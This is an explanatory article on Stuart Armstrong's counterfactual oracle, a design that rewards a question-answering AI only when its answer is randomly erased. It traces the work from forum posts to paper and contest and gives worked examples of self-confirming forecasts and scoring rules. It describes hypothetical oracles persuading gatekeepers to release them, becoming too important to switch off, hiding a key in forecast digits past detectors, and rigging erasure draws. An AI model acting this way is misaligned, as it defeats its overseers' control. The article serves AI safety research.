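# Counterfactual oracles and answer erasure: Stuart Armstrong's designs from forum posts to paper and contest

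## Why an AI that only answers questions can still be dangerous

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions and earns a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer is randomly hidden from every human. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on the design from 2015 onwards. It comes from AI safety research on how people could use a system far more intelligent than themselves without losing control of it. The design is meant to leave such a system with nothing to gain from influencing the people who read its answers.

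In this literature, an oracle is any AI restricted to answering questions. It controls no body or machinery and exchanges only text messages with people, so it can affect the world only through its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), published in *Minds and Machines*. They turned to oracles because the general problem of keeping a superintelligent system with flawed goals from doing harm had proved harder than researchers expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but could still be dangerous.

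### The case for confinement

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) explains why building an AI that only answers questions was worth pursuing. The most obvious reason is that an AI with access to factories could escape its designers' control in more ways than they could list, while an AI in a well-sealed box with a text channel can affect the world only through what it writes.

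Armstrong also imagined libertarians, communists, Kantians and various religious groups each trying to build a safe AI that acts in the world. Each group would have to give the machine most of its own values, which take a long time to describe and differ from group to group. If the same groups tried to build a safe oracle, he argued, they would all want the same thing: a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. He concluded that a safe oracle is "strictly easier" to build than a safe autonomous AI, and perhaps many orders of magnitude easier if the length of the specification is a fair measure of difficulty.

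An oracle can stay in its box, answer accurately and still do damage, because the harm an answer causes may be the only thing that makes it accurate. The argument that oracles are safe assumes that confinement and accuracy are enough to prevent harm.

Armstrong did not think the box was sufficient. He considered further controls, including surrounding it with explosives, resetting the oracle after each run, and checking a random sample of its answers, but found the exercise generally discouraging. He saw the most room for progress in motivation, the search for goals that would lead an oracle to stay in the box and answer truthfully. But he warned that if people train an oracle by rewarding answers they approve of, it learns which answers win approval and so gets practice in influencing people.

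### Persuasion

Armstrong called social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than machines, the oracle's most dangerous tool. An oracle could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, play on rivalries between institutions, or give them a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off.

His evidence was a set of role-playing games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had run about a decade before. Yudkowsky had already warned, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a powerful optimiser with alien values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". In the games, he played a confined AI, and volunteers played a gatekeeper who would receive $10 for keeping it confined. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of the five games. Five games are too few to estimate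 a success rate, and a volunteer with $10 at stake is in a very different position from an operator who fears a catastrophe. Still, the results are evidence against the belief that a person who has decided to refuse will keep refusing.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a small mathematical model of this danger. It treats the oracle as a reward-maximising agent, which picks the output with the highest expected numerical reward. Expected reward is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so an answer with a 90% chance of earning 1 and a 10% chance of earning nothing has an expected reward of 0.9. The oracle can choose from many ordinary answers and at least one, labelled *e*, that leads to its release. Release brings the maximum reward and every other result brings less, so an intelligent oracle chooses *e*, however good its honest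 answers are.

That conclusion follows from the assumptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not know how powerful AI would become or how easily text can manipulate people, so they assumed the worst about both. They reasoned that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. The model therefore sets a standard for designs to meet and does not estimate how likely a real oracle would be to escape.

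Some doubted that an oracle would be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, Holden Karnofsky objected that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took for granted an agent "trapped in a box". Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, preferred what he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal of its own that tricking the driver would advance. He argued that a much more capable AI could work the same way, calculating which action best serves some purpose and showing people the calculation without carrying out the action.

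If Karnofsky was right, there is little danger that a tool AI would persuade people to free it, because it would have no use for freedom. But its answers can still do harm without that motive.

### Answers that make themselves true

In *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad*, Armstrong (2019) imagined the owner of a million-dollar company that makes $100,000 in profit a year. The owner asks a clever AI to predict next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, so next year's profit is zero. If the AI had answered ten million dollars, the owner might have searched the company's projects for the one gamble that could pay that much, cancelled everything else and put all the money into it, and that forecast might have come true as well.

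A prediction is self-confirming, in Armstrong's definition, if it comes true once people generally know it, or if it equals the expected value of what then happens. Such a prediction is a fixed point: publish the number, and the same number comes back as the expected outcome. A rule that Armstrong and O'Rourke used for some fictional companies makes this concrete. Each company's profit equals 70% of what it would have earned had nobody seen a forecast, plus 60% of the published forecast. For a company that would have earned 6:

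- A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong.
- A forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, so the forecast is right.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts therefore does best by forecasting 10.5. It can arrive at this forecast without planning to. A forecaster who sets each new forecast equal to the last result will go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88 and 9.53, and will end up at 10.5.

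The distance between the fixed point and the unread profit depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. If *u* is the unread profit, *a* its weight and *b* the weight of the forecast, the fixed point is *au*/(1 − *b*). It is 10.5 when *b* is 0.6 and 84 when *b* is 0.95, which is fourteen times the unread profit.

The formula breaks down at *b* = 1, and Armstrong gives an example of what can happen then. A donor has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then gives one pound less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives one pound more, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The size of the original cheque doesn't affect either result, and neither does replacing the pound with a penny. Armstrong calls self-confirming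 predictions arbitrarily bad because the feedback loop determines the answer, and the facts the questioner wanted to learn about may have no effect on it.

A fixed point, meaning a prediction that remains correct after people read it, does not always exist. Given a few technical conditions, one exists if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction and stays within a closed interval. For example, no prediction of a donation can be correct if the donor gives a pound more than most predictions but nothing to anyone who asks for more than £1,999,999.

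There can also be several fixed points. The company owner who hears a forecast of a hundred thousand dollars will probably carry on as before and earn roughly that. A reward for accuracy alone does not favour this harmless forecast over a forecast of zero. It may even favour zero, because a closed company earns exactly zero while an open company's earnings are uncertain. Armstrong expected the forecast of zero to become "quite standard" among oracles that learn from the results of their published answers.

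Armstrong was less worried about donors. People deliberate longer over real donations and can't give more than they have, so he thought a self-confirming prediction would often be close to the outcome that would have occurred anyway. The exceptions are predictions that suggest a new course of action, as both company forecasts do. In his most exotic case, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits, read as letters of the alphabet, spell SUPERINT. The owner takes this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which produces exactly that profit. The prediction confirms itself by persuading the owner to act, and Armstrong stressed that the AI need not be malicious to make it.

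Milder loops already exist. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale pointed out in a law review article that a poor automated credit score raises a person's costs and can thereby cause the financial distress it was supposed to measure. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses their article.

The worry predates Armstrong's example. In 2012 readers were arguing about it on LessWrong, the online forum where Karnofsky had posted his critique on 11 May. One commenter argued that oracles are dangerous because they tend to give the prediction most likely to be correct, and a sufficiently powerful one can also model the effects of giving it. Such an oracle would make self-fulfilling prophecies with no regard for human values. Another commenter thought engineers would have to build in this behaviour on purpose, because a natural design would look for the most accurate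 prediction without considering the effect of announcing it. The reply was that a system's output is an ordinary part of the world, with plenty of data about it, so a general-purpose predictor might take it into account by default.

The main question in that exchange is whether the process that selects an answer responds to the answer's own consequences. In 2019, a commenter raised a similar doubt with Armstrong, saying that a simple predictor would find no such tricks in its past data. Armstrong replied that it might learn them gradually. Even routine forecasts change behaviour a little, and an AI that learns which of them come true is also learning how people react. The 2012 discussion also included a remedy, which was to ask for the prediction that would be accurate if a random event discarded it before anyone could use it.

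### The dilemma

Persuasion and self-confirmation both depend on a human reading the answer before the oracle receives its reward, so one natural response is to change the timing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke divide an oracle's work into episodes, each consisting of one question, one answer and one reward. An episodic oracle tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. Without this restriction, an oracle could spread a plan over many answers, each harmless by itself. The restriction is not enough, though, because a great deal can happen between an answer and its reward, such as an owner closing a company or a gatekeeper letting the oracle out of its box.

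Suppose the operators end the episode as soon as the oracle answers, and switch it off before anyone reads what it wrote. Nothing the readers do can then affect the reward, so the oracle has no reason to manipulate them. It also has no reason to be accurate, because next year's profit is still unknown when the episode ends, and a true forecast, a false one and gibberish all get the same reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this arrangement safe but "totally useless".

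A useful oracle needs a reward that depends on how events turn out, but by then readers have normally acted on the answer. Armstrong avoids this problem by hiding a few answers at random, having a machine score those, and giving no reward for the rest. The best forecast for the company in the example is then 6, the profit it would make if nobody saw a forecast, instead of 10.5. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that such a forecast is easier to interpret because the reader doesn't have to work out where a feedback loop would settle.

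### Main steps, 2012 to 2020

- **May 2012:** Karnofsky argues for tools over agents, and LessWrong readers go on to debate self-fulfilling answers.
- **June 2012:** Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom publish their analysis of oracles and ways to control them.
- **2013:** Armstrong's chapter on the risks of oracles appears in a volume edited by Vincent Müller.
- **2015:** Armstrong, in *An Oracle standard trick*, proposes making oracles act as if nobody will read their messages.
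- **2017:** Armstrong and O'Rourke release their paper on the counterfactual oracle and a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of permitted answers.
- **2018:** They revise the paper.
- **May 2019:** Armstrong extends the counterfactual design to simple sequence predictors, and publishes the example of the ruined company.
- **Later in 2019:** Armstrong offers $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle.
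- **2020:** Armstrong announces the results of the contest.

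## From a trick with utility functions to a paper, 2015 to 2018

Armstrong's method of hiding a few answers at random grew out of a broader problem. In a post called *False thermodynamic miracles*, he asked how to build an AI that acts as if some event X were almost certain when its designers are confident that X will not happen. The AI knows everything the designers know and is much smarter than they are, so they cannot deceive it. It also has to behave sensibly after X fails to happen.

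Armstrong's solution changes the AI's utility function without changing its beliefs. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome and plays the same role as a reward.

### Acting as if X were certain

Suppose every outcome without X has the same utility, a constant C, whatever the AI does. Outcomes with X keep their ordinary utility *u*, which depends on the AI's action A. The AI then maximises

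P(not X)·C + P(X)·u(X, A).

The AI prefers whichever of two actions has the higher total. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the terms with C, which are the same in both, and leaves P(X) multiplied by the difference between the two actions' utilities in a world where X happens. Since P(X) is positive, it can't change the sign of that difference. The AI therefore picks the action that would be better if X happened, even when P(X) is so small that the totals barely differ.

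For example, an AI might buy supplies for a town where the chance of a flood is one in a million. Sandbags are worth 8 in a flood and 2 in a dry year. Sunshades are worth 1 in a flood and 9 in a dry year. The modified utility function gives every dry year a value of 5, whatever the AI bought.

| Purchase | Ordinary expected utility | Expected utility when every dry year is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
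| Sandbags | 2.000006 | 5.000003 |
| Sunshades | 8.999992 | 4.999996 |

The ordinary AI buys sunshades, while the modified AI buys sandbags because they score seven millionths higher. A perfect maximiser would act on that difference, but a real system with slightly noisy estimates could easily miss it.

The AI that buys sandbags still puts the chance of a flood at one in a million, so a dry year doesn't contradict its beliefs. It buys sandbags because the purchase affects its utility only if there is a flood. An actual false belief would cause more trouble, because an intelligent system would keep finding evidence against it and might carry the error into its other conclusions.

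The derivation also requires that the AI cannot influence X, because C drops out of the calculation only while P(X) is fixed. If the AI in the example could cause a flood, it would gain by doing so, because sandbags in a flood are worth 8 and a dry year is worth only 5. If dry years were worth 20, it would try to prevent floods instead. Armstrong assumed that P(X) was fixed, and said he was more interested in theoretical flaws than in the practical problem of guaranteeing this.

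One commenter at first misread C as something the AI could choose in place of *u*. On that reading, C had to be low, and the AI would act only if the tiny probability multiplied by *u* exceeded C. It would stop once it saw that X had not happened, so the setup would be a sort of off switch. In fact, the AI gets C whenever X fails to happen, whatever it does, so it gives up nothing by acting. The commenter came to see this and wrote that maximising the whole sum is the same as maximising *u* on the assumption that the unlikely event occurs. Armstrong later added the equation to the post and thanked a reader called TylerJay.

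### The signal in the gas

Armstrong's example is a signal travelling down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a dormant AI at the far end. If any other code arrives, the dormant AI erases itself. Very rarely, the random motion of the gas molecules could wipe out the signal and write another in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle. A watching AI has a utility function that is constant in every world without such a miracle.

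In the worlds that count for the watching AI, 100 random digits come out of the wire. The chance that they form the right code is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so the watching AI acts as if the dormant AI will stay off. It still expects the code to get through, and the code almost certainly does. Once it has, the only worlds that still count are those where the gas overwrote the signal with an identical one. This is the false miracle of the title, and the watching AI now acts as if the dormant AI is on.

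The watching AI knows in advance that it will change course like this. Armstrong explained why it still makes its original plan by comparing how likely the different cases are. If ε is the chance of a miracle:

- **No miracle (1 − ε):** The right code arrives and the watching AI changes course, but nothing it does affects its utility.
- **A miracle that reproduces the right code (ε × 2⁻¹⁰⁰):** The watching AI changes course, and its actions count.
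- **A miracle that produces a wrong code (ε × (1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰)):** The watching AI keeps to its plan, and its actions count.

Wrong codes make up nearly all the cases that count, so the watching AI plans for a wrong code.

The scheme makes the AI behave more extremely than a strong belief in miracles would. One commenter imagined a device that makes miracles slightly easier to detect but destroys the Earth if it detects none. A person who thought a miracle very likely might still refuse to use it, in case they were wrong. The watching AI would use it, because a destroyed Earth without a miracle has the same utility as any other outcome without one. When Armstrong applied the scheme to oracles, the oracle became indifferent to what happened whenever someone read its answer, so it had no reason to manipulate or protect its readers.

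Another commenter worried that as evidence against the miracle accumulated, the few remaining hypotheses in which it had occurred might be bizarre, such as a demon faking the AI's observations, and the AI would then base its plans on the demon. Armstrong accepted the concern but thought it solvable, and he did not expect anyone to build the version with a wire and a gas. One reader offered a simpler version in which noise occasionally flips a single bit. This avoids the awkward case of a signal overwritten by itself, and Armstrong thought it seemed to work.

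A commenter made the more general objection that people who can't yet build an ordinary safe AI without bugs are unlikely to build an elaborate trick without bugs. Armstrong replied that there was no trick, because the AI "knows everything about the setup, it just doesn't care". The commenter accepted this but pointed out that the scheme still needs an unusual utility function and extra machinery, which together might be harder to get right than the utility function people wanted in the first place.

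### An oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answer

In the same discussion, Armstrong described two uses for the scheme. One involved explosives, which he had already considered using to control an oracle. If an AI's utility is constant in every world where a certain wire in the detonator carries its signal, the AI gains nothing by disarming the explosives. The other was an oracle whose utility depends only on worlds in which nobody reads its message.

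He had set out the oracle version in *An Oracle standard trick*, a post of a few paragraphs published on LessWrong on 3 June 2015. It recommends that designers pass every oracle's output through a random process like the one in the gas, so that the oracle acts as if its message will never be read. Armstrong proposed this precaution as the default because he saw no reason to leave it out of any design that allowed it.

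Some designs do not allow it, because a person has to read the answer before anyone can judge it. For example, a programmer might require a human to confirm that the message makes sense, to prevent the oracle from answering with a list of the positions of trillions of atoms. As a fallback for such cases, Armstrong proposed isolating the first reader from the rest of the world. The designers would then choose a different X, so that the oracle acts as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that person can tell anyone about the message. The oracle could still gain by manipulating the isolated reader, but not by using that reader to influence anyone else.

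Several readers took this to mean that the oracle would believe in the bomb, and one worried that such a belief would spoil its other answers. Armstrong repeated that the oracle would have no false beliefs and added a note saying so to the top of the post. His reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because an oracle with accurate beliefs still chooses its answer to suit a world with a bomb in it, which is the wrong world for some questions.

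A commenter raised a related objection that applies even without the bomb. The commenter argued that if companies and traders rely on an oracle's forecasts, the oracle will describe a world that has just lost them, so the more useful its forecasts have been, the less accurate they will become. Losing one forecast among hundreds may have little effect, but suddenly losing the whole oracle could move the stock market.

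Another commenter asked why an oracle that acts as if nobody is listening would send any messages. Armstrong answered that the original utility function gives it a reason to send them, and that the modification only removes its incentive to have them read. He preferred to put the change in the utility function because he thought an AI that rewrites its own code would be more likely to preserve its values than an odd decision rule. But he did not specify the original utility function, so the trick removes a reason to manipulate people without settling what would make the oracle's answers accurate.

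### Getting one honest bit

Three months later Armstrong (2015), in *Optimiser to Oracle*, combined the trick with a way of getting a truthful answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether building a dam would increase a region's expected harvest by more than some amount *c*. The scheme uses a boxed AI that can output only 1 or 0, and it works as follows:

1. The designers give the AI the harvest as its utility function.
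2. They modify that function so that the AI acts as if its own output decides whether the dam gets built, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
3. They modify it again so that the AI acts as if a rare random event will stop anyone from recording the output.
4. They subtract *c* from its utility if it outputs 1.

If the AI expects a harvest of 12 with the dam and 7 without it, and *c* is 3, then an output of 1 is worth 12 − 3 = 9 and an output of 0 is worth 7, so the AI outputs 1. If *c* is 6, an output of 1 is worth 6, so the AI outputs 0. From these two answers, the questioner learns that the AI estimates the dam's benefit at between 3 and 6. The random event almost never happens, so people get to see the output.

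Armstrong thought the advantage of the method was that it could get the truth out of an AI without having to define truth. More exactly, it gets the AI's own estimate. It never compares that estimate with the actual harvest, so an AI that understood agriculture poorly would give an honest but wrong answer.

Around this time Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was developing a related scheme in which a few randomly chosen cases go to a human for feedback.

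### Three designs, then two

In *Three Oracle designs*, posted on 20 July, Armstrong (2016) shared a first draft of a paper on three designs: the Counterfactually Unread Agent, the Verified Selective Agent and the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent. He joked that they needed better names. Each was meant to give accurate answers without manipulating anyone, as long as its users followed the rules, and each suited different kinds of question.

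The Counterfactually Unread Agent takes its name from the 2015 trick and is evidently an early form of the counterfactual oracle. The Verified Selective Agent seems to be the forerunner of the low-bandwidth oracle, which selects its answer from a list and gets its reward after someone checks the result. The name of the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent suggests an AI whose goals concern only a simulated world and a limited period.

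Armstrong also considered what would happen if people built each design slightly wrong. He concluded that the Counterfactually Unread Agent and the Verified Selective Agent would remain safe, but the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent would not. This is probably because the virtual-world design's safety depends on a complete separation between the simulation and reality. If its goals extended even slightly to the real world, or past the time limit, it would again have something to gain from the people reading its output. The paper, which came out in 2017, had only two designs and omitted this one.

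### Alice, Eve and the key

In November 2017 Armstrong, the sole author, posted the paper to the preprint repository arXiv under the same title as the 2016 draft. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) presented the danger as a problem in cryptography, with the field's traditional characters. Alice questions an oracle, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every message Alice receives. Eve wants to learn a secret key, and if she does, the oracle gets the highest possible reward.

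The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to let the oracle out of its box. Nobody knows how to model such an argument, but Armstrong reasoned that a longer message has a better chance of persuading her, so he replaced the argument with a key of unknown length. He suggested thinking of Eve as the part of Alice's brain that can be manipulated. Alice could use automatic detectors to block obvious attempts to pass on the key. Unless the detectors were perfect, the oracle could find a message that got past them, perhaps a long one with the key hidden inside.

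This replaces a question about psychology with one about quantities of information, which suits an oracle that must choose from a short list. It fits self-confirming predictions less well, because the forecast of zero that closes a healthy company is one digit long and no limit on length would block it. In the counterfactual design, the length of the key doesn't matter. Alice reads an answer only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and the episode has ended, so the oracle would gain nothing by printing the whole key.

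The 2017 design adapts the formula from the 2015 post, with erasure as X, zero as C and a score for accuracy as *u*. The thermodynamic miracle only had to be possible, because a perfect maximiser would plan for it anyway. Erasure, however, has to happen sometimes, because an oracle that learns from its rewards needs some scores from erased answers. In the paper, an automatic system stores the erased answer, waits for the outcome and calculates the score.

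Armstrong tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Their average profits ranged from 23 down to −2, and publishing a forecast changed them according to the 70% and 60% rule described earlier. The network learned only from erased forecasts. As expected from the design, its error on those forecasts fell with training, while its error on published forecasts never dropped below a certain level. For the top company, the correct forecast if nobody reads it is 23, but publishing that forecast raises the average profit to 29.9.

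The error for published forecasts stayed high because the network was learning to predict profits when forecasts went unread. It would have fallen if the network had trained on published forecasts. Every company has a fixed point under the rule, meaning a forecast that is still correct after it is published, and for the top company this is 40.25. Armstrong therefore overstated the problem when he wrote that no published forecast could be correct unless the profit was zero, on the grounds that 70% and 60% do not add up to 100%.

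Armstrong also returned to slightly faulty designs. Both of the remaining oracles are episodic, so he asked what would happen if an oracle also gave a little weight to later episodes. It might hide pieces of the key in the last decimal places of successive forecasts, where small changes hardly affect the score. His remedy was to allow fewer digits, so that hiding a message would reduce the oracle's reward by more than it could expect to gain. This works only if the weight on later episodes is small. If the restriction to single episodes failed entirely, he wrote, there would be no safety at all.

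### Questions from the forum, and the revision

When Armstrong announced the paper in a post called *Oracle paper*, readers questioned him on this restriction. One suggested that a counterfactual oracle could give the key in answer to every question, since Alice would eventually read it. Armstrong replied that the episode would be over by then. Another asked whether he was assuming that the AI would "play nice". He answered that people give the oracle its reward and can define that reward one episode at a time. His answer covers what the oracle is rewarded for, but not whether training on such a reward would produce a system that pursues only that reward. On training, Armstrong said only that people could do it in episodes too.

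After an erasure, Alice must not repeat her question until events have settled it. If she asked again at once and read the new answer, the oracle would be forecasting a world in which she had read an answer after all. A reader proposed removing the need for this rule by making the oracle assume that all its future answers would go unread too. Armstrong objected that this assumption describes a very unlikely world. If the chance of one erasure is 1 in 100, the chance of three in a row is 1 in a million. By then Alice would probably be frustrated and behaving oddly, and every answer would reflect that. He preferred to keep the rule and make erasures rarer.

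The paper reached its fifth version in June 2018, with Xavier O'Rourke as co-author and the shorter title *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Citations use both titles and spell his surname both O'Rourke and O'Rorke. The new version replaced Alice, Eve and the key with a decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that chooses actions and receives rewards. It represented the danger as *e*, the output that leads to the oracle's release. In 2017 Armstrong had called the oracle with a list of permitted answers "on-policy", meaning that it makes predictions about the world it expects to see, in which people read its answer. The revision renamed it the low-bandwidth oracle, after the small amount of information it can send.

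The paper on the counterfactual oracle is a preprint and, unlike Armstrong's 2012 article with Sandberg and Bostrom, does not appear to have been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

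## The reward rule, step by step

The counterfactual oracle has to work in a setting where at least one possible output, *e*, frees the oracle and earns it the maximum reward. Bigger rewards for honesty can't help, because no honest answer can earn more than the maximum. The designers can't ban *e* either, since they don't know which message it is. But they control the rule that turns events into rewards, and they can write it so that the oracle earns nothing when someone reads *e*.

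Armstrong called this worst-case approach an omnipotence test, but he also saw a use for the design in much weaker systems. He regarded news aggregators that show people stories that confirm their views as weak manipulative oracles, and thought the counterfactual design could help make them more impartial.

### One episode

Suppose a company's owner wants a forecast of next year's profit, and the operators have set the chance of erasure at 1 in 100. The episode runs as follows:

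1. The owner defines a number F, here the profit, and names a source, such as the company's accounts, from which a machine can later read its value.
2. The oracle outputs a forecast, *o*, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether the erasure event, E, happens.
4. In 99 cases out of 100 it does not. The oracle immediately receives a reward of 0, the episode ends and the operators shut the oracle down. Only then does the owner read the forecast.
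5. In the remaining case the forecast never leaves the box. An automated judge stores it, waits for the accounts, compares the forecast with the actual profit and gives the oracle a score, which ends the episode.

Armstrong writes the rule as R′ = I_E · R. R is the accuracy score, and I_E is an indicator that equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Under this rule, *e* is a poor choice for the oracle. If the owner reads it, the message may well work and the oracle may go free, but the oracle's reward for the episode is already fixed at 0. If the judge scores it, *e* counts only as a forecast, and probably a bad one. An honest forecast earns the same 0 when the owner reads it and a better score when the judge scores it. However, the rule doesn't make *e* harmless, because the owner would still read it if an oracle produced it by accident.

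### Why the honest forecast scores best

The score R has to come from a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by stating its true expectation. Armstrong gives a general recipe for such rules. Take any smooth function *g* that is strictly convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. The score for a forecast *o* when the outcome is F is

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o),

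where g′(o) is the slope of the graph at *o*. To find the score on the graph, draw the straight line that touches the curve at *o* and read off its height at F.

Now let μ be 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that erasure happens. (The symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value, and the plain E for erasure.) Because the score changes along a straight line as F changes, the average score after an erasure is the height of that line at μ. The oracle's expected reward is therefore

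P(E) · [g(o) + (μ − o)g′(o)].

A line that touches a bowl-shaped curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so its height at μ is less than g(μ) unless it touches the curve there. The oracle therefore earns the most reward by forecasting *o* = μ, the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. The chance of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so, as in the 2015 derivation, it doesn't affect which forecast is best.

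This proof depends on two independence conditions. Armstrong states the first as 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E), so after an erasure the expected outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is P(E | o) = P(E), so the forecast can't change the chance of erasure.

The simplest choice of *g* is g(o) = o², whose slope is 2o. The score is then

o² + 2o(F − o) = F² − (F − o)².

The last term is the squared error of the forecast. An erased forecast can't affect F², so the oracle does best by minimizing the squared error. If the company would earn 6 without a forecast, an erased forecast of 6 scores 36, and an erased forecast of 10.5 scores 15.75.

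The judge can score an erased forecast with either this rule or the negative of the squared error, but the choice would matter greatly if the owner read the forecast before the judge scored it. Under the 70% and 60% rule for the fictional companies, a forecast of 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5 and scores 110.25. A forecast of 100 leads to a profit of 64.2, so it is badly wrong, but it scores 2,840 because F² is so large. Larger forecasts score even higher. An oracle that could influence profits would do best under this score by exaggerating without limit, while under squared error it would do best by forecasting 10.5.

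The second condition matters because the oracle might otherwise gain by interfering with the draw. Under negative squared error, a perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. A forecast that the owner reads always earns 0, the best possible reward, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would have a reason to do so. Under the score with F², an accurate forecast of 6 earns 36 when erased and 0 when read, so the oracle would have a reason to cause erasures.

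The choice of score also determines which property of an uncertain outcome the oracle reports. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) presents a 1971 theorem by Savage that, under mild conditions, the only scores that reward a forecaster for reporting the expected value are those of the form S_g, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. Armstrong's recipe therefore produces essentially all such scores. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, does not have this form. It rewards reporting the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

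Gneiting illustrated the difference with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A forecaster who knew the true expected price each day had an average absolute error of 0.97, while one who always forecast 0.05 had an average of 0.96. On squared error the informed forecaster did clearly better, averaging 5.07 against 7.61. The median price was 45.5% of the expected price, so an oracle scored on absolute error would learn to report less than half the expected price, which is what the questioner wanted to know.

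### Asking for the most likely outcome

The same rule works for yes-or-no questions if F equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. The expected value of F is then the event's probability. Armstrong extended this to questions such as "Which company will make the most profit, and how likely is that?" The oracle outputs an outcome *x* and a probability *o*, and the judge scores *o* as a forecast of whether *x* happens.

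Whichever outcome the oracle names, it does best to state that outcome's true probability *p*, which earns it g(p) on average. It therefore names the outcome with the highest g(p). If *g* is increasing, this is the most likely outcome, so Armstrong requires *g* to be increasing as well as convex for this kind of question.

For example, suppose three companies have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of making the most profit if nobody reads the answer.

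| Company | Chance of making the most profit | Expected score with g(o) = o² | Expected score with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

With g(o) = o², which increases between 0 and 1, the oracle names company A. With squared error it names C, the least likely of the three, because a confident "probably not" has a smaller average error than a forecast of 50%. For yes-or-no events, negative squared error equals S_g with g(o) = o² − o, which decreases until *o* reaches 0.5.

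The two scores were interchangeable when the owner fixed F in advance. Here the oracle chooses which event F refers to, so it can affect the F² term even though nobody reads its answer.

### What the owner can ask, and when

An automated judge has to work out the value of F, so the owner must define F completely before the oracle answers. "What profit will the accounts show?" is specific enough, but "Will it be a good year?" isn't until someone defines "good". Armstrong considered letting a person supply some or all of the value of F after an erasure. He warned that this would take great discipline, because the person would have to judge the outcome dispassionately without knowing what the oracle had predicted. The design also assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the judge.

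The oracle can answer at any length, and it can answer several questions in one episode, for a reward of

R′ = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

A single draw covers all the answers. If the operators made separate draws for the sales and profit forecasts, the owner might read the sales forecast while the judge was waiting to score the profit forecast. Actual profit would then reflect the owner's reaction to the sales forecast.

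Several answers together can also give conditional probabilities. If the oracle gives a 0.3 chance of a new factory and a 0.12 chance of both a new factory and record profits, the chance of record profits given a new factory is 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4. This figure doesn't show that the factory would cause the profits, because the owner may be more likely to build one when business is already good.

Once the owner has read an answer, that oracle's episode is over, and the owner can question another oracle immediately. After an erasure the owner has to wait, because the owner's actions during that time determine the oracle's answers in all the other cases. The oracle predicts a world in which someone asked for a forecast and didn't get it, which can differ from a world without an oracle. If the owner would respond to an erasure by postponing an investment, every forecast describes a company that has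 postponed it.

Asking again after an erasure is more damaging. Suppose the unread profit is 6, the chance of erasure is still 1 in 100, and the owner allows one repeat. The judge scores the second answer only if both answers are erased, so the best second answer is 6. If the first answer is erased, the owner has a 99% chance of reading the second, which would raise the profit to 7.8. The best first answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782. With two repeats, it is about 8.86. If the owner always keeps asking until an answer gets through, the only forecast the oracle can give consistently on every attempt is 10.5, the fixed point that erasure was supposed to avoid.

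In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to repeat a question after its answer is erased, because they will want all their questions answered. They say that rephrasing a question or breaking it into parts causes the same problem. An owner who can't repeat a question about profit might ask about next year's tax bill and work out the profit from that. The judge would then score the erased forecast against a world that had received much the same information. So the ban has to cover every question whose answer would reveal the erased answer, which is much harder to enforce than a ban on repeating the same wording.

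This ban would be unnecessary if the oracle assumed that all its future answers would go unread, as suggested in the discussion of *Oracle paper*. Apart from Armstrong's objection about the frustrated questioner, the drawback is that a learning system would receive very few scores, because the reward rule would produce one only if every attempt at a question ended in erasure. With three attempts, only one question in a million would produce a score, compared with one in a hundred under the ordinary rule.

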